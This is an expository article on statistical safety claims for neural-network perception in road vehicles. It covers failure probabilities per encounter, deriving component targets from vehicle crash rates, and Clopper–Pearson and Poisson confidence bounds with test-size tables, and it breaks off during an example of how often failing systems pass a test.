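# Statistical confidence and Bayesian uncertainty in safety arguments for learned perception in road vehicles

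## What a statistical safety claim about a perception model says

A perception component is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as the positions of nearby cars and pedestrians. It now usually relies on a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that developers adjust to fit labelled example images. Nobody writes the network's rules or can simply read them off afterwards. Such networks make mistakes, so anyone who connects one to a brake or a steering wheel has to argue that the dangerous mistakes are rare enough. Much of that argument is statistical. Developers test the component on many examples, count the failures, and infer how often it would fail on the road. Engineers call the whole structured argument, together with its evidence, a safety case.

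### A detector that triggers the brakes

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a simple, open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, the system passes the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector, a widely used kind of network called YOLOv5, which outputs a box around each pedestrian it finds. A second network then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects implausible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full force.

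SMIRK's developers gave it a very small operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system has to work. The domain covers single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

A *miss*, or false negative, is a pedestrian the detector fails to report. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a reported pedestrian who does not exist, and in SMIRK it can lead to "ghost braking". Borg and colleagues rated the missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, although the driver can still brake after a miss but can do almost nothing about a sudden full stop. A *localisation error* is a real pedestrian reported in the wrong place or at the wrong size. SMIRK's requirements allow a position error of up to 50 centimetres. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems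 (AMLAS)* (Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a size limit, in which the box may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian.

SMIRK's limits are 7% for misses within 50 metres and 0.1% per image for false alarms within 80 metres. False alarms are measured per image because nobody can count all the places where a detector rightly reported nothing. At SMIRK's ten images per second, a detector running continuously at the false alarm limit would report a phantom pedestrian every 100 seconds on average. This rate is tolerable because the system uses the camera only when the radar detects something on a collision course.

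Missing an object in one image rarely causes harm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a scenario with a stopped car ahead, in which a tracker retains objects from earlier images and loses the car only after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses then lead to a crash. SMIRK also has a requirement for sequences of images: in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. If misses were independent, a detector with a 7% miss rate would achieve this in only about 96% of sequences, so it could meet the per-image limit and still fail the sequence requirement.

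It therefore makes sense for a safety argument to count encounters rather than images. An *encounter* is one approach to one object or hazard. It usually spans many images but counts as a single trial. A *safety-relevant failure* is a perception error that could lead to harm in the situation where it occurs. The *failure probability* is the chance of such a failure per encounter, and the *failure rate* is the expected number of them per hour or per distance driven.

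### Why a deterministic program has a failure probability

A trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, concludes that each response of a learned sign detector in an aircraft braking system is therefore systematically right or systematically wrong. It is fair to ask how failure probabilities can apply to such a network, and engineers have asked the same about ordinary software for decades. Pai notes that the prevailing aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and require a rigorous development process instead.

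Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, answered the objection by distinguishing a fault from the failures that users see. A fault always produces the same failure on the same input. But nobody can predict which inputs will arrive, and nobody knows which untried inputs trigger a fault, since a developer who knew would fix it. The sequence of failures in use is therefore uncertain even though the program is deterministic. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, describes the faults of automated vehicles as "failure regions" in the space of possible situations, which the vehicles enter at random as they drive.

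In Pai's definition, the failure probability is the sum of the relative frequencies in operation of all possible inputs on which the network's response is wrong. Suppose a detector's only error is that it always misses people in dark coats in front of dark hedges. If one encounter in 2,000 is of this kind, the failure probability is 0.0005. If the car moves to a district with more hedges, where the share is one in 200, the failure probability rises to 0.005, even though the software is unchanged. A failure probability is therefore meaningful only for a network in a particular domain.

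Strigini reports that many engineers scoff at such numbers and would rather put the effort into hazard analysis and good design. He agrees that this work is necessary, but replies that some requirements, such as "improve road safety", are quantitative from the start, and someone has to check whether the work achieved them. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, add a reason specific to learned components: faults very probably remain in them after development, and good techniques exist for estimating how often those faults will become active. They still ask for a separate argument that developers removed faults as far as reasonably practicable. That seems right, because a developer could meet a lenient numerical target while leaving easily avoidable faults in place.

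### Why testers have no complete specification

Engineers normally check a program against a specification, which fixes the right output for every permitted input. For a detector, the top-level requirement is easy to write. Salay and colleagues (2017) observe in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that "identify pedestrians" is a complete requirement, and an engineer can trace it to the hazard of hitting somebody. The next level is harder to write because it must define what counts as a pedestrian.

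*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers the dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot". This excludes someone in a wheelchair, whom a car should also not hit. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" would include the occupants of other cars. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. This is better, but it is unclear whether it covers a child on a scooter, and it still does not define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. SMIRK's developers narrowed the concept to upright people and did not design their detector for anyone sitting or lying on the road.

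According to Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, rules can only partly capture human categories like this one, and people need examples for the rest. Developers therefore train a network, but the training examples cannot replace the missing specification. A specification covers every case, possibly infinitely many, while a training set is finite, may be unrepresentative, and often contains too few dangerous situations because these are rare. Salay and Czarnecki also estimated that, without a specification, engineers cannot use about half of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, when each method is weighted by how strongly the standard recommends it. This estimate generously assumes that engineers can understand the implementation.

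Practitioners describe the same difficulty. One interviewee in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said it was "quite hard to have very precise or detailed specifications" for every function of a driving system, and described high-level measures of safety and performance in their place.

That leaves testing on labelled examples. People judge whether each image shows a pedestrian, and testers count how often the network disagrees with them. The vagueness of the concept "pedestrian" carries over into the labels. Czarnecki and Salay suggest measuring this vagueness by how often labellers disagree with each other.

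### The parts of the claim

Since testers can check only a sample of cases, the claim they can support has this form:

> In this operational design domain, the failure probability per encounter is below *p*, with confidence *c*.

Kläs and colleagues give an example for a component that recognises stop signs, using single images as the unit. The domain is public streets in Germany, *p* is 0.002 and *c* is 0.9999. Given 100,000 test images that all show a stop sign, they calculate that the network must miss fewer than 149. A network with a true failure probability of exactly 0.002 would miss about 200 on average. The limit is lower than that because, at the required confidence, such a network must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the test by luck.

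The phrase "in this domain" limits the claim, which no longer applies if the car leaves the domain, for example by crossing into France. The claim also depends on the mix of conditions inside the domain, so a test set with little rain supports a claim about a domain with little rain. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) warn in *CUBICS* that one overall failure probability can hide weaknesses in particular situations, such as heavy rain.

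**"Failure"** covers only some wrong outputs. In the stop-sign example, a failure occurs when the component misses a sign and does not flag its output as possibly wrong. A flagged miss does not count, because the warning would let the rest of the vehicle respond. A mechanism that raises such warnings during driving is called a *runtime monitor*. The claim does not cover false alarms, which would need a separate claim with different test images.

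A car photographs a stop sign many times on its way to the junction, so 0.002 per image is a different claim from 0.002 **per encounter**. Converting the per-encounter figure to a rate per hour also requires knowing how many stop signs the car meets in an hour. For whole vehicles, Strigini uses a template of the same form, with accidents per mile.

The *p* in "below *p*" is an upper limit that developers derive from the safety target for the whole vehicle. Test results then have to show that the true value is below this limit.

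**"With confidence *c*."** SMIRK's 7% limit on misses comes with no confidence level. Six misses in 100 images and 6,000 in 100,000 would both meet it, although the smaller test is far weaker evidence. A *confidence bound* is an upper limit on the failure probability that takes the size of the test into account. If many teams each ran a valid test and computed a 95% bound, about 95% of their bounds would lie above the true failure probability.

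The 95% is the share of bounds that would lie above the true value if the procedure were repeated many times. Any single bound either lies above the true value or does not, as Greenland and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. Even the long-run figure holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. This matters a good deal when *c* is 0.9999, because few assessors could honestly put the chance of a serious flaw in their sampling or labelling at less than one in 10,000.

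Most readers of a safety case instead want the probability that the component meets its target. A *credible bound* provides this. It is an upper limit below which the true failure probability lies with a stated probability, given the data and a *prior*. The prior is the probability distribution assigned to the failure probability before anyone sees the test data, and the assessor has to defend it.

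People often mistake a confidence level for the probability that a claim is true. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how people read statistical results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. Experience made practically no difference. An engineer who writes "with 99.99% confidence" should expect many readers to take it as a 99.99% probability that the system is safe enough.

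### How often it fails, and how doubtful one output is

A statistical safety claim concerns the component's long-run record. Engineers use "uncertainty" both for this and for doubt about a single output at a single moment. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives an example of the second kind. As a car approaches a stop sign, the detector's confidence rises and then drops. At 25.55 metres, where the car must start braking to stop in time, the mean predicted probability of a stop sign is about 0.05, while the analysis requires 0.75. The car could respond to that low probability by slowing down as a precaution, but the probability does not measure how many stop signs the detector misses in a year.

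An overall failure probability does not identify which outputs are wrong. A component that fails once in 10,000 encounters may give no warning when it fails, and a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) criticises earlier work for linking a model's own uncertainty to its accuracy, because uncertainty reflects the model's internal state, while measuring accuracy requires a comparison with the truth. Such a comparison can show whether a model is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In a calibrated detector, about 90% of the detections with a score of 0.9 are correct.

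The stop-sign claim of Kläs and colleagues involves both kinds of uncertainty. A missed stop sign counts as a failure only if no warning accompanies it, so good uncertainty estimates for individual outputs lower the failure probability of the whole component.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers also sort uncertainty by its source. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of knowledge or data, and more data can reduce it. A detector whose training images contained no wheelchairs has epistemic uncertainty about wheelchairs, and a few thousand suitable images would remove much of it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise or ambiguity in the input itself. If a dark smudge at 80 metres could equally be a person or a post, more training images will not help the detector tell which it is.

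Aleatoric uncertainty is commonly described as "irreducible", which is true only for a fixed set of measurements. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features can reduce it. For example, a second sensor or a sharper camera may well distinguish the person from the post. Bickford Smith and colleagues call the usual discussion of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty incoherent. Researchers have used each term for several different mathematical quantities, and a method that estimates one of them may estimate another poorly. The simple distinction still helps an engineer choose between collecting more training images and buying a better sensor.

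It also applies to the test. An assessor's uncertainty about the true failure probability is epistemic, and more test encounters will reduce it. They won't change the failure probability itself, which developers can lower only by improving the component or restricting the domain.

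## Setting a failure target for the perception component

Developers derive the detector's limit *p* from a safety target for the whole vehicle. They decide how much harm the vehicle may cause per kilometre, allocate part of that to one kind of accident, and divide that part by how often the vehicle meets the situation in which the accident can happen.

### Criteria for acceptable risk

Safety engineers have several rules for deciding how much harm is acceptable, and the rules lead to very different numbers.

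Under the principle of *minimum endogenous mortality*, a new technical system may add only a very small amount to the rate at which people die anyway. The limit is set in deaths per person per year, so developers have to convert it into a rate per distance. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is one death per 100,000 people a year. *Quick Facts 2024*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives 11.54 road deaths per 100,000 people. If automated vehicles did all the driving in the United States, they would have to be more than eleven times safer than present traffic. At current American mileage, that means about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per kilometre. Agence Europe's *Number of road deaths decreased by 2% between 2023 and 2024* gives 45 deaths per million inhabitants for the European Union, so automated vehicles there would have to be four and a half times safer.

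A *positive risk balance* requires automated vehicles to cause fewer crashes, on average, than human drivers do. For deaths on American roads, this target is about ten times less strict than the illustrative mortality limit. Because the criterion is an average, a fleet could meet it while killing more pedestrians than human drivers do, provided that it saved enough vehicle occupants.

The third rule is that risk should be *as low as reasonably practicable*. Developers keep reducing risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. What counts as practicable depends on the technology and the business case, so the rule gives no fixed number. A stop-sign recogniser that misses one sign in 200 might be the best anyone can build at a reasonable price, but a car that relied on it would still regularly drive through stop signs. Engineers therefore apply this rule only below a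 fixed upper limit, which must come from another criterion, such as the other two. In a separate argument about removing faults, Kläs and colleagues apply this rule alongside a numerical limit.

### How often human drivers crash

Showing a positive risk balance requires a human crash rate for comparison, and official statistics include several. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) estimates 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3,294 billion vehicle miles, or about 5,300 billion kilometres. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police. The US National Safety Council (NSC) includes unreported crashes and estimates 13.1 million.

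Developers also have to choose between counting crashes and counting the vehicles involved in them. Many crashes involve two or more vehicles, while the total distance includes each vehicle's travel separately. The rate at which a single vehicle is involved in crashes is therefore the number of vehicles involved in crashes divided by the total distance.

| Event (United States, 2024) | Number | Per km driven | One every |
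|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash (NHTSA) | 6.18 million | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 860,000 km |
| Vehicle in a police-reported crash (NHTSA data in NSC) | 10.9 million | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 480,000 km |
| Vehicle in any crash, reported or not (NSC) | 23.3 million | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 230,000 km |
| Crash with non-fatal injuries (NHTSA) | 1.68 million | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 million km |
| Death (NHTSA) | 39,254 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 135 million km |

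The first three rows could each be mistaken for "the human crash rate", but they differ by a factor of almost four. An automated car will look worse than it is if its developer compares all its crashes, however minor, with police reports, and better than it is if the developer compares only its serious crashes with the third row.

The benchmark also changes over time. The American death rate was 1.26 per 100 million miles in 2023 and 1.19 in 2024. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives 1.10 for 2025, or about 6.8 × 10⁻⁹ per kilometre. A limit set at the 2023 rate would therefore be about 15% above the human rate for 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* has the newest figure, an early estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. This is best compared with the 1.05 for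 the first half of 2025, which was also below its full-year rate. Road deaths are falling in Europe too, where ETSC's *New EU figures show 3% dip in road deaths* (2026) gives a preliminary count of 19,400 for 2025.

Which human drivers to use for comparison is also debatable. Crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 30% of American road deaths in 2024. Excluding those deaths but keeping the total distance the same lowers the death rate from 1.19 to about 0.83 per 100 million miles. A vehicle that matched the average driver would therefore be more dangerous than a sober driver.

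### From collisions per kilometre to failures per encounter

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund et al., 2020) illustrates the next step with a deliberately simple case. A car drives at constant speed along a straight, single-lane, one-way road, where stationary objects sometimes block the lane. From each set of sensor readings, called a frame, the perception component makes a new estimate of the distance to the nearest object. If an estimate is shorter than a braking threshold, the car brakes as hard as the road surface allows until it stops.

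The threshold is longer than the car's stopping distance, which leaves a buffer. One sufficiently short estimate within the buffer is enough to stop the car in time. The car hits the object only if every estimate in the buffer is too long. This gives a simple product:

> expected collisions per km = expected objects per km × probability of hitting an object

The number of objects depends on the road, and for a given speed and braking capability, the probability of hitting one depends on the perception component. A team can therefore survey the road and test the component separately, and reuse the survey after retraining the network.

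Vaicenavicius and colleagues set a goal of fewer than 10⁻⁵ collisions per kilometre, or one in 100,000 km. Suppose that road statistics show fewer than 0.01 objects per kilometre, which is one per 100 km. The car may then hit at most one object in 1,000:

> 0.01 objects per km × 0.001 collisions per object = 0.00001 collisions per km

The claim that testers have to support is now specific:

> In this operational design domain, the failure probability per encounter with a stationary object is below 0.001, with a stated confidence.

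The 0.001 figure depends on how often objects occur, so it is not a general standard for detectors. If objects were ten times rarer, a failure probability of 0.01 would meet the same goal.

**Adding the error allowances.** Both bounds come from samples, and either could be wrong. Let α₁ be the allowed chance that the bound on objects is too low, and α₂ the same for the bound on the failure probability. The product can exceed the goal only if at least one bound is wrong. The chance that at least one of two things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so the combined confidence is at least

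> 1 − (α₁ + α₂)

Two 95% bounds therefore support a conclusion at 90% confidence. A team that wants 95% overall could use 97.5% for each, or 99% for the road and 96% for the detector if detector tests are more expensive. If the two data sets are independent, the combined allowance falls only slightly, to α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂, which is 9.75% instead of 10% for two 95% bounds. The number of bounds matters much more, because ten bounds at 99% together guarantee only 90% confidence.

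**Assuming the worst about frames.** The car gets several chances to notice each object, and it is tempting to multiply the failure probabilities of the separate frames. But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so an error in one may well recur in the next. Vaicenavicius and colleagues say that little is known about this dependence. They assume the worst case, in which a failure at the position where the component is most reliable always comes with failures at all the others. The probability of failing throughout the buffer is then no lower than the probability of failing at that best position, and it can never be higher:

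> probability of hitting the object ≤ smallest failure probability at any single position in the buffer

In an invented example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with ten frames per second and a 10-metre buffer, gets five estimates, and the probability that all five fail must be at most 0.001. If errors were independent, the component could fail in a quarter of all frames, because 0.25⁵ is just under 0.001. Under the worst-case dependence between errors, it could fail in only one in 1,000 frames at the position where it fails least often.

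To prove that a car is unsafe, Vaicenavicius and colleagues reverse the assumption and treat the errors as independent, with one extra frame in the car's favour. With six frames and exactly 0.01 objects per kilometre, the failure probability would have to be above about 0.32 at every position for them to show that the car misses the goal. Between 0.001 and 0.32, the method cannot show whether the car meets the goal, so a team whose detector falls in that range has to learn something about how its errors cluster.

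Testers can draw test frames at random from the buffer, because an average is never smaller than the minimum. They cannot measure every position and choose the lowest result, since the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. The random draw must not depend on what the sensors report. If testers took only frames in which the car believed that an object was near, they would leave out the failures they were looking for.

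The goal of 10⁻⁵ is illustrative and lenient. It is about five times the rate at which American vehicles are involved in police-reported crashes, and it covers only one type of collision. If a developer instead aimed for 2 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per kilometre in total and allotted a tenth of this to collisions with stationary objects, the failure probability on the same road would have to be below 0.00002, which is fifty times stricter.

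### Hazardous misperception patterns

Real traffic contains many other hazards, and a crash often requires a series of errors. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose a safety case template that covers such cases. Its basic unit is the *hazardous misperception pattern*, which pairs a driving situation with the sequences of perception errors that would lead to dangerous behaviour in it. In one of their examples, a car is waiting to turn left at an intersection, and the pattern consists of enough missed or misplaced detections of an oncoming car to make the waiting car turn too early. Errors about a parked car behind it would not count.

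For each pattern, the probability of a crash is a product of three factors:

> crash probability = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is how often the driving situation arises. The misperception rate is how often the error pattern occurs in that situation. The crash rate is how often the two together end in a crash, and a cautious developer can set it to 1. Developers then add up the results for all patterns, plus a residual for hazards that no pattern covers, and the total must stay below the vehicle-level limit. They can give a larger share of this limit to the hazards that are hardest to control.

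A team can split the misperception rate further by conditions that affect what the sensors can see, such as rain, glare or crowded scenes. Most of this breakdown depends on the task rather than on the network, so after retraining, the team needs only to repeat the tests of the network and recalculate the totals.

Salay and colleagues try the template on a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h in a small German city. The component is PointPillars, a network that detects objects using lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, and a crash requires the component to miss the stopped car in at least 14 of them, the same minimum as in the similar scenario with a tracker and nine consecutive misses.

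| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Observed misses per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit used in the argument | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total, and the weighted result is about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from crowded scenes, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars there. The upper limit for crowded scenes is high because it is based on only 67 frames. More test data from crowded streets would probably reduce the calculated risk more than a better network would.

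The calculation also treats misses as independent, the opposite of Vaicenavicius and colleagues' choice. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably miss it in every later frame. If 6.7% of stopped cars were unusual in this way, the failure probability per approach would be at least 0.067, almost 6,000 times the figure for ordinary scenes.

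### Why errors per frame say little about harm

The final result of this case study, 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, is a bound on the probability of a crash per frame, so comparing it directly with a human crash rate per kilometre would lead to the wrong conclusion. The system processes ten frames per second. At 40 km/h the car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so there are about 900 frames in a kilometre and the bound becomes 2 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometre. That is one crash every 5,000 km, or about a hundred times the rate at which American vehicles are in police-reported crashes. The bound is not a forecast, because Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped car at every intersection and counted every pattern as a crash.

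Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, start from a pedestrian detector with a benchmark score of 90.2%. They calculate that a majority vote over three frames would raise this to 97.3%. The calculation holds only if the frames are independent. If the detector misses the same people in all three frames, voting adds nothing. The score is also an average precision, which summarises the trade-off between misses and false alarms over a range of thresholds, so it is not the probability of detecting a pedestrian.

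An experiment shows how much the arrangement of errors matters. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated an automated car that had to cross a street at an intersection without traffic lights, where five vehicles on that street had right of way. They altered the information passed from perception to control by hiding a real vehicle, adding a phantom one, or introducing a blind region, a delay, or one of two kinds of position error. They ran 8,695 simulations without these "hallucinations" and 9,661 with the injection module switched on.

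The experiments used five hallucination probabilities between 1% and 50%. In *intermittent* runs, the program randomly determined in every control cycle, about 69 times per second, whether a hallucination occurred. In *permanent* runs, it did so once at the start, and any hallucination lasted until the end. At the 10% setting, about a tenth of all cycles are wrong under both schemes, but intermittent errors are scattered over every run, while permanent errors fill one run in ten.

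The results are odds ratios. The odds of a collision are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without, and each ratio compares the odds in runs with an injection to the odds in runs with no injection.

| Setting | Odds ratio for a collision |
|---|---|
| Probability 1% | 0.64 (not significant) |
| Probability 5% | 1.00 (not significant) |
| Probability 10% | 2.36 |
| Probability 25% | 3.47 |
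| Probability 50% | 8.53 |
| Intermittent, all probabilities | 2.34 |
| Permanent, all probabilities | 3.86 |

More frequent errors led to more collisions. Permanent errors were clearly worse than intermittent ones even though the average share of wrong cycles was the same, so counting errors per frame would not have distinguished the two.

The odds of a collision also depended on which car the perception error affected. Hiding the first crossing car, or adding a phantom in its place, gave an odds ratio of 6.09, while the same errors for the third car gave 0.24. Delaying the information by 0.29 seconds had no detectable effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

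These numbers come from one simulated intersection and a simplified controller, so they will not carry over to other roads. The baseline must also have differed from the other runs in something besides hallucinations. The average closest distance to another vehicle was 8.62 metres in the baseline and 1.73 metres shorter in the permanent runs, but the five probability settings imply that only about 18% of the permanent runs contained a hallucination. To account for the difference, those runs would have had to lose about 9.5 metres on average, which is more than the entire baseline distance. Comparisons among the runs with injection, such as permanent against intermittent, are therefore more trustworthy than ratios to the baseline.

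### Optimistic exposure and missing hazards

A target can also be wrong because the exposure estimate is too low. If the road in the braking example had 0.03 objects per kilometre, the car could have three times as many collisions as the goal allows, even with a detector that passed every test. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest taking the number of objects from traffic or driving statistics, but such records can be very incomplete. Police reports cover fewer than half of the crashes that NSC estimates occur, and a box that falls off a lorry and harms nobody is even less likely to be recorded. A high confidence level does not correct for this, because it accounts only for random variation in the sample.

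A failure probability averaged over distance can understate the failure probability per encounter. If a tenth of all driving takes place in storms, and the detector fails in 0.5% of encounters during storms and 0.05% otherwise, the failure probability weighted by distance is 0.00095, just under the limit of 0.001. But storms also bring down branches. If half of all objects lie on the road during storms, the failure probability per encounter is 0.00275, nearly three times the limit. Salay and colleagues give a similar warning about rain, which is more common in situations with slippery roads, so they condition each rate on the driving situation. Exposure can also depend on the car. If developers program it to avoid busy roads because its detector performs badly there, a later change to its route planning will invalidate the old estimate.

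Hazards missing from the decomposition get no target. In the braking example, Vaicenavicius and colleagues treat unnecessary braking as harmless. A component that reported an object directly ahead in every frame would therefore meet the 0.001 limit, but the car would be unable to drive. On a real road, another vehicle could also hit it from behind. Vaicenavicius and colleagues recognise this and propose handling false alarms in the same way, with one bound on how often the triggering conditions occur and another on how often the component then raises a false alarm.

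The template of Salay and colleagues includes a residual term for forgotten hazards. To estimate it, they suggest using a list of NHTSA pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6% for everything else. They point out that this assumes automated vehicles crash in the same ways as people. That is doubtful for perception errors in particular, because an automated vehicle may brake for a pedestrian who isn't there, which human drivers rarely do. In their case study, they leave the residual blank and consider only missed detections, although perceiving a stopped car in the wrong lane or at the wrong speed could also cause a crash.

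Developers can extend the list as they find new hazards, but some crashes will result from rare combinations of conditions that nobody thought to list. Vaicenavicius and colleagues concede that for a black-box system, brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare for these.

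## Bounding the failure probability from test results

To check a component against a limit such as the 0.001 per encounter in the braking example, testers put it through many encounters, count the failures and calculate an upper confidence bound on the failure probability. The component passes if the bound is below the limit.

### The exact binomial bound

Suppose testers draw *n* encounters at random from the operational design domain, and the component fails in each with probability *p*, regardless of what happened in the others. (Encounters from a single rainy afternoon would break this assumption, because they share the same rain.) The probability of seeing no failures at all is then

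> (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A component with a failure probability of *p* = 0.001 per encounter has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 encounters without a failure, so a failure-free run of that length is weak evidence that *p* is below 0.001. The chance drops to 5% at 2,995 encounters and is lower for any larger *p*, so testers who see no failures in that many encounters can state with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.001.

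For other limits, they solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *n*. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

> *n* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

If the component fails *k* times, testers need the probability of *k* or fewer failures:

> P(at most *k* failures) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* encounters are failures. The sum decreases as *p* increases, and the upper bound is the value of *p* at which the sum equals 5%. Any larger *p* would make such a good result less than 5% likely. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) urged researchers to report classification results with a bound of this kind. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals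 for the detection probability of a perception component because their coverage never falls below the stated level. Kläs and colleagues' limit of 149 missed stop signs in 100,000 images comes from the same kind of calculation at 99.99% confidence.

For small *p* and large *n*, the Poisson distribution is a very good approximation and easier to work with. It depends only on the expected number of failures, μ = *np*:

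> P(at most *k* failures) ≈ e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + … + μᵏ/*k*!)

If μ is the expected number of failures in the test, setting the Poisson probability of seeing no more failures than were observed to 0.05 gives μ = 3.00 for no failures, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. Dividing μ by the limit on the failure probability per encounter gives the number of encounters the test needs.

| Limit on *p* | 0 failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
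|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 | 7,750 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 | 77,500 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 | 775,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.74 million | 6.3 million | 7.75 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47.4 million | 63 million | 77.5 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 474 million | 630 million | 775 million |

At one encounter per kilometre, the last row would require at least 300 million kilometres of driving.

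Dividing μ by the number of encounters gives the bound on the failure probability. With two failures in 5,000 encounters, the observed failure rate is 0.0004, less than half the limit of 0.001. However, the 95% bound is 6.30 / 5,000 = 0.00126, which exceeds the limit, so the component does not pass.

The same multipliers apply to events per hour or per kilometre if the events occur independently and at a constant rate. If surveyors find no objects in the lane along 300 km of randomly chosen road, they can claim at 95% confidence that there are fewer than 0.01 objects per kilometre, which is the other figure in the braking example.

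### The chance that a good component passes

The 95% confidence level limits how often bad components pass. It does not by itself determine the probability that a good component passes, which statisticians call the *power* of the test.

The test that requires 2,995 encounters without a failure has very little statistical power, meaning that it often rejects components that meet the requirement. A component with a true failure probability of 0.0005, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time. A component with a failure probability ten times lower than the limit would still fail the test about one time in four. To have an 80% chance of passing, a component would need a failure probability more than 13 times lower than the limit.

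Passing any test in this table supports the same claim, that *p* is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. A good component is more likely to pass the longer tests, which allow some failures.

| Failures allowed | Encounters | Chance of passing if *p* = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% |
| 12 | 19,439 | 82% |

Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculated the smallest test that gives this component at least an 80% chance of passing. At 92% confidence, the test needs 15,922 samples and allows up to ten failures. At 99%, it needs 31,839 samples. Even the smaller test needs more than five times as many samples as the test that allows no failures, although the component is well within its limit.

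The closer the true error rate is to the limit being certified, the longer the test must be. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers systems that answer only when they appear reliable enough, and calculates how many answers a developer must check to certify that at most 10% are wrong. The calculation requires an 80% chance of success for each of 50 groups of cases, and 95% confidence that all 50 certificates are correct. Each group needs 450 checked answers if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%.

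Their formula first finds the largest number of failures a component can have and still pass the test, then uses the binomial distribution to calculate how often a component with a given true failure probability would stay within that number. A team can do this before collecting test data, but it has to guess the true failure probability, usually from results during development. If the guess is only slightly below the limit, improving the component first will probably cost less than the test.

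### What 95% confidence does not mean

A developer might expect that 95% of the components that pass are good enough. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, show how far this can be from the truth. Imagine 1,000 systems that all go through a test at 95% confidence:

- 200 of them are good enough, and the test has 50% power, so 100 of these pass.
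- 800 are not good enough, but 5% pass by luck, which is 40 systems.

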